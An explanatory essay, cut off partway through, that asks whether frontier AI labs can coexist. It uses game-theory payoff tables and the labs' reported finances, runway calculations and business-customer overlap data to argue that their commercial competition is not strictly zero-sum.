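# Can frontier AI labs coexist, or does competition force a zero-sum race for power?

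## What does "zero-sum race" mean when it is said of AI labs?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Only a handful exist. They sell similar products to the same customers and seek money from the same investors, and their leaders say that competition makes it hard for any one lab to slow down, even when they think slowing down would be prudent. Commentators often call this a zero-sum race. The phrase combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the labs are racing, meaning that they are developing capabilities as fast as they can. The second is that whatever one lab gains, the others lose.

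As of late November 2026, two of the leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are stand-alone companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, and its largest partner is Microsoft. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and first sold shares to the public on 19 November. The other American labs are part of larger businesses: Google (part of Alphabet) makes Gemini, Meta makes the Muse models, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, became a wholly owned subsidiary of his rocket company SpaceX in February, according to Tech Trenches' *Five Little Pigs*. The leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models), all known for open models, which anyone can download. Ownership matters because a conglomerate can use its other income to fund a lab through bad years. Anthropic has told investors that "substantially all of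 our revenue" comes from its AI tools, and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* contrasts this with the advertising business that Google and Meta could fall back on.

### Three meanings of "coexist"

In the weakest sense, labs coexist if they stay in business alongside each other. Many people with money at stake expect this. In *AI's endless game of thrones*, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be the bigger concern, because large customers need to shop around.

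A more demanding sense is mutual restraint, or pacing, in which the labs advance capabilities only as fast as safety work keeps up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in a September 2026 essay, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed it. International Business Times noted in *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* that the launches continued anyway. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala counted 12 new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks after 7 October in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). That count is a poor measure of speed at the frontier because it includes small, cheap models, but it gives little sign of a pause.

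The most demanding sense is power-sharing, a lasting division of control over advanced AI, or of its proceeds, that neither side gains by breaking.

None of these guarantees the others. Two labs could both grow rich while each pushes the other to move faster than either thinks is safe. The researcher Jacob Coxon made roughly this charge when he left Anthropic in September, writing of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", in a post that Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A pact to slow down could also hold while one of its members went bankrupt for ordinary commercial reasons.

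### What the labs compete for

Strictly, a contest is zero-sum when the payoffs always add up to the same total, and positive-sum when all sides can gain at once. Which term fits AI labs depends on what they are competing for, and no lab has said publicly what would count as winning.

OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times Anthropic's. For 2026, Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $53 billion, while OpenAI expects its own to reach $35 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. The comparison is rough because the two companies book sales through cloud partners differently. Still, on these forecasts OpenAI would nearly triple its revenue in the same year it fell behind Anthropic, which could not happen if the two were competing for a fixed amount of revenue.

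Market share is different, because shares always add up to 100%. On the same figures, OpenAI's share of the two firms' combined revenue fell from about three quarters to about two fifths. Executives who judge themselves by share would call that a defeat, but share can also be measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told an interviewer that token volume is a better guide than revenue, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Anthropic Is Public*. The two measures can differ widely. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many models, open models handled more than half of the tokens in August, while Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending.

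Competition for investors' money is only partly zero-sum. The supply is limited in any one month, and analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought that the first lab to list its shares might leave too little demand for a second. Early access to chips, data centres and talent was at stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026). Over a longer period, though, the supply has proved elastic. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI also raised another $11 billion privately that month.

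The labs also own pieces of each other and trade with each other. Google holds about 13.7% of Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*, so it recovers about 14 cents of every dollar of market value that moves from Google to Anthropic. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, bought Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The most striking case is xAI, SpaceX's AI arm, which Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The same article gives the payments at full capacity as about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as the $3.2 billion at which Tech Trenches puts xAI's revenue for all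 of 2025. Few firms in a purely zero-sum contest would sell a rival the main input of its product.

Power comes closest to a zero-sum prize, because having power over others means that they have less over you. The Spectator Australia's *The race to superintelligence* (2025) gives the popular version, in which whoever owns the winning model will dominate the world. The technical term for such an owner's position is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. But the winner may be unable to control what it has built, and the race is not zero-sum if both sides can lose outright. *Keep the Future Human*, a critique of the race between countries, identifies control as the unstated assumption behind racing, and the point also applies to companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a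 decade above 10%.

### Three invented games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, allows a more exact definition. A game has players, the choices open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. Payoffs can include more than money. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it lists its shares, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose.

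A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

In the games below, Lab A and Lab B each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. The numbers are invented for illustration. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

**Constant-sum game (invented numbers)**

| | B holds back | B races |
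|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back too and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by holding back and 5 by racing. Either way, A gets 3 more by racing. The same is true for B, so both race, and this is the only equilibrium. Every cell adds up to 10. Subtracting 5 from each payoff would make every cell add up to zero without changing either lab's choice, which is why "constant-sum" and "zero-sum" are equivalent. Mutual restraint gives each lab 5, the same as mutual racing, so the labs have nothing to negotiate about.

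**Prisoner's dilemma (invented numbers)**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does. A lab that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both labs therefore race, and again there is no other equilibrium. But this time each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. The labs' combined payoff is 6, 4 or 2 depending on what they choose, so the game is not zero-sum, and an agreement to hold back would benefit both labs if they could enforce it.

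**Assurance game (invented numbers)**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a lab that rushes ahead runs a serious risk of losing control of its own system. A now does best to hold back if B holds back, but still does best to race if B races. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both labs hold back and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so holding back is better when *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 3*p* for holding back and 1 + 3*p* for racing, so racing is better by one point even if A is certain that B will hold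 back.

Labs therefore race in the constant-sum game, in the prisoner's dilemma, and, if they distrust each other, in the assurance game. Only the constant-sum game is zero-sum, so observing a race does not establish that the contest is zero-sum.

A small loss from racing is also enough to make the game no longer zero-sum. If each racing lab in the constant-sum table loses one point to waste or danger, the payoffs become 5 each when both labs hold back, 7 for a lone racer and 2 for its rival, and 4 each when both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a nuclear arms race with the same structure: a side loses 1 point by building weapons, and a side that alone has them takes 2 points from the other. The taking is zero-sum, since one side gains what the other loses. But the point lost by building weapons goes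 to neither side, which gives both a reason to want a treaty.

A race can even be good for both racers. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each in a single round, while two safe players earn 1 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, because both players choose to race and both prefer that outcome to mutual safety. Over many rounds, however, unsafe development builds up risk. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping that risk. Once the risk passes about 13%, the safe pair does better and the game becomes a social dilemma.

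### Which game are the labs in?

Researchers disagree about which game describes an AI race. Amanda Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that AI developers who aim for good outcomes face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs anything extra, as *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recounts. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, but it classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. Among those who model states, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, assumes a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, all cited in *Are we Doomed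 to an AI Race?* (2026), instead see a trust dilemma, in which restraint is rational because a race raises the threat of great-power war and loss of control.

Public statements by politicians and executives are limited evidence of which game the labs are in. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a reason to race when a rival is racing, which is the best reply in all three tables, so his statement fits any of them. To tell the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game, we would need to know what a lab would do if it were sure that its rival had stopped.

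The labs' calls for joint restraint are somewhat more informative. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reads the company's filing as saying that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A lab has reason to want a joint slowdown in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, but not in the constant-sum game, where it would gain nothing from one. So if the labs mean what they say, they do not believe they are in a zero-sum contest. But they may not mean it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, and a lab that has fallen behind could welcome a slowdown just to catch up.

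### The argument as a chain

The argument that competition must end with one lab dominating the others relies on more than a payoff table. Its usual parts combine as follows.

1. **Labs need money.** Since late 2025 Anthropic alone has committed itself to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at its pace in the first half of 2026.
2. **Money needs better models.** More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old.
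3. **Better models shorten the race.** Labs use their models to build the next ones. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals without it.
4. **The first lab to finish takes power**, and takes it for good.
5. **So no lab can afford to leave a rival standing.**

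The argument begins with labs competing for money, which several of them can make at once. The zero-sum conclusion appears only after the prize changes to power.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on whether a lab has to keep releasing stronger models to stay solvent. Steps 3 and 4 depend on when the first lab to get far ahead would take everything. Whether several labs can prosper at once matters for step 5, because a market with room for only one would eliminate the rest without any struggle for power.

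Even if steps 1 to 4 all hold, step 5 still requires that going faster is in a lab's interest when it is dangerous, and that two rivals cannot hold each other to a slower pace. Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races bear on both points, as does what happened when labs held back. Step 5 would also fail if two labs could share power and keep to the agreement, since neither would then need to get rid of the other.

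## Does a lab have to keep releasing stronger models to stay solvent?

If slowing down would bankrupt a lab, commercial pressure alone would keep the race going, whatever the labs believe about power.

### The bankruptcy argument

A lab pays for a model long before the model earns anything. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic also buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how well models it hasn't built yet will sell.

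Once a model is on sale, its price comes under pressure. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold. The labs do much of the cutting themselves. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in October at half the price of two other models in its range. Lower prices need not mean thinner margins, and Anthropic credits part of its cuts to greater efficiency. But a lab that stopped improving its models would have to match its rivals' prices with an older model that costs more to run.

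Customers can also leave. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or cancel with little or no notice. Axios described the industry lead passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic between the autumn of 2025 and the following spring, and found that corporate IT departments were avoiding long commitments so that they could switch. The account of who led is a journalist's reading of momentum, and a lab can lose the lead without losing most of its customers, but few buyers seem to be locked in.

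Finally, investors decide whether to fund the next model partly by how well the last one did. New releases helped raise OpenAI's annualised revenue by about 20% in July, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, which drew on the Financial Times. In The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, an unnamed source attributed the company's recovery from a slower period to demand for its newer models and its business products.

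Together, these facts suggest a downward spiral. A lab that stops improving its models has to cut prices and loses customers. Investors see its growth slow and hold back their money, and the lab can no longer pay for the computing power it ordered when it expected to grow.

### What the accounts show

How close the labs are to such a spiral depends on their finances, and the evidence is much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It published the document in October and amended it on 2 November. US listing rules require audited accounts for full years but allow unaudited ones for the quarters since. The 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* is therefore more reliable than the company's figures for 2026.

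OpenAI also filed confidentially in June but has published no accounts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety concerns. Some experts suspect he also worried about how the stock market would value a company with such large losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. OpenAI's recent results come from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Its forecasts come from a presentation that the Financial Times saw, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. OpenAI declined to comment on the forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030*, whose headline uses Singapore dollars.

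The run rates in the table are recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Most of the Anthropic figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | about $10bn |
| Run rate (that quarter times four) | about $68bn | about $40bn |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57bn | $10.9bn, before pay in shares |
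| Cash | $131.8bn on 30 September | $122bn raised in March, on course to run out by 2028 |
| Computing | $895.4bn of purchases and leases agreed, nearly all for computing | $856bn of spending planned for 2026–2030 |
| New money in November | about $105bn | about $15bn |
| Basis | Company filing; press reports for November | Investor documents and unnamed sources, through the press |

The two operating losses are not quite comparable. OpenAI's excludes $2.6 billion that it paid its staff in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Including that, its loss is about $13.5 billion.

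Anthropic's reported net loss is misleading. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of charges this year involved no cash, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic had borrowed by issuing convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, noted that the company's day-to-day operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

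The danger for Anthropic is the $895.4 billion it has promised to pay, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. (Totals vary with what they include. Kahn counted $475 billion for cloud contracts alone, and up to $750 billion with chip leases.) Roughly half falls due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of $68 billion. If revenue stopped growing today, computing would cost nearly $40 billion a year more than Anthropic takes in, before salaries, fees to cloud partners and other costs.

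Anthropic can fill a gap of that size for some time. It expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its stock-market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and it sold another $26 billion of shares privately. With its September balance, that comes to about $237 billion. On these figures, the company looks able to afford a pause of some months but not a permanent halt to growth. It wrote in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

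OpenAI has less financial room. It expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a five-year total of $840 billion. It plans to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else over the same period, which leaves a shortfall of $278 billion, down from the $305 billion it forecast in May. The money it has raised since March covers about half of the shortfall, so OpenAI depends on outside investors even if everything goes to plan.

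The forecast is also sensitive to changes in revenue and spending. If revenue came in 10% lower and spending stayed the same, the shortfall would grow to $362 billion. If OpenAI spent a third less on computing and still earned the forecast revenue, the shortfall would disappear. But it might well earn less, since part of that computing serves customers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts without faster growth, according to a report that Axios cited.

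### How long could a lab afford to pause?

A lab's runway is how long it can pay its bills from the cash it has. It equals that cash divided by the yearly shortfall, which is outlay minus gross profit. Gross profit here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers, and outlay means everything else the lab spends.

Suppose a lab has $20 billion in cash, earns $15 billion a year in gross profit and spends $25 billion a year. Its cash falls by $10 billion a year, so it will run out in two years. Now suppose the lab stops developing stronger models and loses 40% of its gross profit as customers leave.

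**Runway of a lab that pauses (invented numbers)**

| | Gross profit | Outlay | Yearly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $15bn | $25bn | $10bn | 24 months |
| Pause, same outlay | $9bn | $25bn | $16bn | 15 months |
| Pause, outlay cut by $5bn | $9bn | $20bn | $11bn | about 22 months |
| Pause, outlay cut by $10bn | $9bn | $15bn | $6bn | 40 months |

If the lab keeps spending as before, the pause brings bankruptcy nine months closer. If it can save $10 billion a year by training less, the pause delays bankruptcy by 16 months. Pausing delays bankruptcy only if the lab saves more than the $6 billion a year it loses in gross profit, which is 24% of its original spending.

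So the bankruptcy argument depends heavily on how much of a lab's spending is fixed, and most of Anthropic's appears to be. About 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If the same share of the invented lab's spending were fixed, it could cut no more than $5 billion, and its runway would shrink slightly, to 22 months. This estimate is rough because the 80% is a share of long-term contracts, not of one year's spending.

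The 40% loss is just as uncertain. Customers would leave if a rival had a better model, but those who move to each new model might stay if their lab stopped releasing them. Anthropic's heavy reliance on sales of recent models therefore doesn't necessarily mean the loss would be much larger. A lab that paused alone would probably lose more customers each month, while a lab whose rivals also paused could keep selling models that were still among the best available.

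Anthropic's third quarter is some evidence against the idea that customers desert a lab as soon as it falls behind. Mowshowitz thinks the quality of the company's models slipped relative to its rivals': users disliked several versions of Opus, its Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Revenue still grew by 47% over the previous quarter, although that was a marked slowdown and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a small loss. But Anthropic lagged only somewhat, for one quarter, and kept releasing models, so its results are weak evidence about what would happen to a lab that released none for a year.

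### Could a lab live off its existing models?

Serving existing models is very profitable. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for the computing its customers used, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. Its operating loss came mainly from spending on research and development, which a pause would reduce.

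A lab with fixed computing contracts can more easily stop training stronger models if it has another use for the computing. Anthropic says it has more demand than it can serve, and it devotes at least two thirds of its computing to training, research and internal work. A lab in that position could stop a large training run and use the freed chips to serve customers. Anthropic brought in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Additional spending would bring in less per dollar, because the lab would have to cut prices to sell much more and demand for an ageing model would fade, but the revenue would still help pay for the contracts.

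A lab could also rent out computing capacity it does not need, as SpaceX does in its deal with Anthropic. But SpaceX owns those chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. A lab that rents its capacity might need its supplier's permission to sublet it.

A lab can also stay solvent without releasing every model it trains, because it can keep a stronger model for its own use and profit from the model's work. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. A lab that improved its products this way could keep earning money while withholding a model it considered too dangerous to sell. That would ease the pressure to release stronger models without necessarily slowing their development.

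Google and Meta are under even less financial pressure to keep releasing stronger models, because they have advertising income, so weak AI sales alone would not make either insolvent. But their funds are limited. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from investors in its largest share sale ever, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

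A lab can miss its targets and still be solvent, meaning able to pay its debts when they fall due. OpenAI missed its own revenue and user targets early in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. In November investors still valued the company at $1.25 trillion, about 47% more than in March.

### Contracts, staff and investors

Defenders of the bankruptcy argument can reply that a lab's contracts are more rigid than this suggests. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036 or pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity. A lab that stopped expanding could therefore both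 owe money on old contracts and lose access to new funds.

A lab that stopped building the most capable systems might also lose researchers who want to work on them, and shares are a weaker reason to stay when their price is falling. But haste can drive people away too. Anthropic warns in its filing that morale could suffer and employees could leave if they come to believe the company is not living up to its safety mission, which is why many of them joined. A pause they considered necessary might help keep them.

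The most serious objection is that a lab that slows its releases would lose investors' confidence, and it applies above all to OpenAI. In November OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to CNBC reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The round may still reach $20 billion, according to *El gigante detrás de ChatGPT cerró un acuerdo multimillonario*, from the Argentine site El Destape. Yet OpenAI had not paused its releases, and its revenue had just risen by about half in a quarter. El Destape linked the lower target to a steep fall in AI shares. Releasing new models evidently does not guarantee funding, and a lab can lose investors for reasons that have little to do with how fast it releases them.

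Anthropic's listing also shows how quickly a lab's valuation can change. Investors' estimates of its value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed some of its finances, and by early November some potential buyers valued it at $1.2 trillion. Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that its shares opened on 19 November at a price that again valued it at around $2 trillion. A lab that had to raise money while its valuation was down could be in trouble even if its models were good. That is a reason to hold a large cash reserve, which would also make a pause easier to afford.

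Shareholders cannot simply vote for a faster pace at Anthropic, because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure new systems were safe, adding that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". The shares rose by more than a third that day, so the promise did not deter buyers, perhaps because they doubted it would cost them much. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) recounts remarks to Fortune in which Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

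### AI developers that fell behind

Several AI developers have already failed to keep up. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a rival to ChatGPT. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses.

Adept, which was developing AI agents for office work, decided in June 2024 that building its own general models would take too much fundraising. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and part of its team, and licensed its technology. Two months later Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and Character.AI began to rely more on models that others had built.

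Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, came closest to bankruptcy. New investors rescued it in June 2024 and appointed a new chief executive. Its suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released it from $300 million in future payments.

xAI, whose revenue in 2025 was only about a quarter of OpenAI's, found a richer owner in SpaceX and has gone on developing Grok.

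None of these companies went bankrupt, but Inflection and Adept stopped competing to build the strongest models. Small labs that fell behind have tended to lose their independence, and their people and technology have usually gone to a larger company. None of these labs had held back for safety, so their histories are only indirect evidence of what a deliberate pause would do to a leading lab.

Today's leading labs would also be much harder to rescue, because few companies could take on commitments of $895 billion. But their size gives them some protection. Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business expect much of their revenue to come from contracts with OpenAI, according to Reporter.gr. Suppliers that depend on one customer may ease its terms rather than let it fail, as Stability AI's suppliers apparently did.

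## Can several frontier labs prosper at the same time?

Two labs can both grow while taking customers from each other if enough new customers arrive. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues each rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, but those totals don't show how much of either lab's growth was business taken from the other. Data on single launches and individual customers are better evidence of that.

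### What a launch does to rivals

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, tracks seven AI mobile apps worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025, using data from the market-research firm Sensor Tower on downloads, daily users and consumer spending through the app stores. It compares the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches. Total daily users rose after every launch, by 13.7% on average, and app revenue rose by 12% on average. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude's daily users doubled and ChatGPT's also grew. Claude's user base grew too when OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. The paper concludes that the "winner-takes-all" picture of AI appears wrong, at least for now.

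The comparison cannot show that a launch takes no users from rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's app would have grown from 100 million to 114 million users in a month, but the launch takes 5 million of them. The app still grows to 109 million. Detecting the loss would require knowing how fast the app would have grown without the launch, and the paper gives no such baseline. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that some launches came so close together that the same burst of growth may count towards several of them.

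ChatGPT's record is consistent with rivals taking its users or attracting new people to AI apps. Its share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79% over the period, while its daily users more than tripled, from 122 million to 392 million. An 89% share of the December 2025 market would have given it about 50 million more. OpenAI lost those people to rivals only if they would otherwise have used ChatGPT, and some of them probably wouldn't have used an AI app at all.

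A bigger limitation is that the study covers only consumers' phones. Claude had only about 0.5% of daily users on them, yet Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI because most of its revenue comes from businesses, whose contracts don't go through app stores. The paper also appears on the website of a consultancy, Charles River Associates, and relies on commercial data that outsiders cannot easily check.

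### Customers who pay two labs

Ramp, a company that handles card payments and invoices for more than 50,000 US businesses, publishes a monthly index of how many of them pay each lab. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their business customers a month, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were buying a second product.

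Firms might keep both, giving different tools to different teams. Or they might be trying Anthropic before settling on one supplier, in which case the overlap should shrink. The table compares the January figures with those in Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

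**Share of US businesses on Ramp that pay for AI**

| | Any AI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 44.8% | 14.3% | 35.8% | at least 5.3% |
| January 2026 | 46.8% | 19.5% | 35.9% | 16% |
| April 2026 | 50.6% | 34.4% | 32.3% | at least 16.1% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 44.8% | 40.6% | at least 28.6% |

Each minimum is the two labs' combined share minus the share of firms that paid for any AI. In October 2026 that was 85.4% minus 56.8%, so at least 28.6% of firms paid both labs. That is half of the firms that paid for AI, and well above the 16% that Ramp measured in January. Firms have not been settling on one supplier so far.

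In April, by contrast, Anthropic gained 3.8 points and OpenAI lost 2.9, while the share of firms that paid for any AI rose by only 0.2 points. Some firms evidently dropped OpenAI, and many of them probably moved to Anthropic.

Ramp also seems to have revised its older figures. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) gives OpenAI's share in October 2025 as 40.6% and Anthropic's as 16.6%. On those numbers, OpenAI's share among businesses was the same a year later, while Anthropic's had nearly tripled.

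The index has other weaknesses. It counts the firms that pay a lab but not how much they pay, and Ramp's customers are mostly American, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Ramp also has a commercial interest, since it sells a tool for switching between models, according to The Stack's *First Stripe, now Ramp joins the AI model routing business*. Still, a chart in Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It shows the share of enterprises using three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%.

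Counting customers can hide a shift in spending. If a firm moves its main workload to Anthropic but keeps a few cheap OpenAI subscriptions, it counts as a customer of both. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two labs' revenue, so a few such moves could matter more than thousands of small subscriptions.

The best-known estimate of spending shares, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gives Anthropic 55% of what enterprises spend on models through APIs, close to double OpenAI's share, according to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. APIs let software call a model, with charges based on use. Menlo is not a neutral source, since its stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $22.5 billion at the listing price, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*. The estimate also understates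 Google's share, because Google sells much of its AI to businesses as part of larger packages.

Whether one lab's gain is another's loss depends mostly on whether total spending keeps growing, and on Ramp that growth has nearly stopped. Spending on tokens jumped 42% in July, then rose only 1.5% across August and September, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's token sales on Ramp fell 13% in September. Because total spending barely changed that month, other suppliers must have gained roughly what Anthropic lost.

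In October businesses spent 1.65% more while the average price of a token fell by 21%, so they got nearly 30% more tokens for almost the same money. Customers gained much more from this than the labs did. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* suggests that the number of new customers is levelling off, so further growth will have to come from existing customers using AI more. There are some signs of new uses, such as customer support, which rose from 0.8% of the spending Ramp could assign to a department in June to 13.3% in October. If growth stalls, though, the labs could end up in a nearly zero-sum contest for revenue, even if their technology and intentions don't change.

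### Would the market tip to one lab?

A market tips when one firm's lead helps it win more customers, until it has nearly all of them. The usual causes are network effects, switching costs, learning from users and economies of scale.

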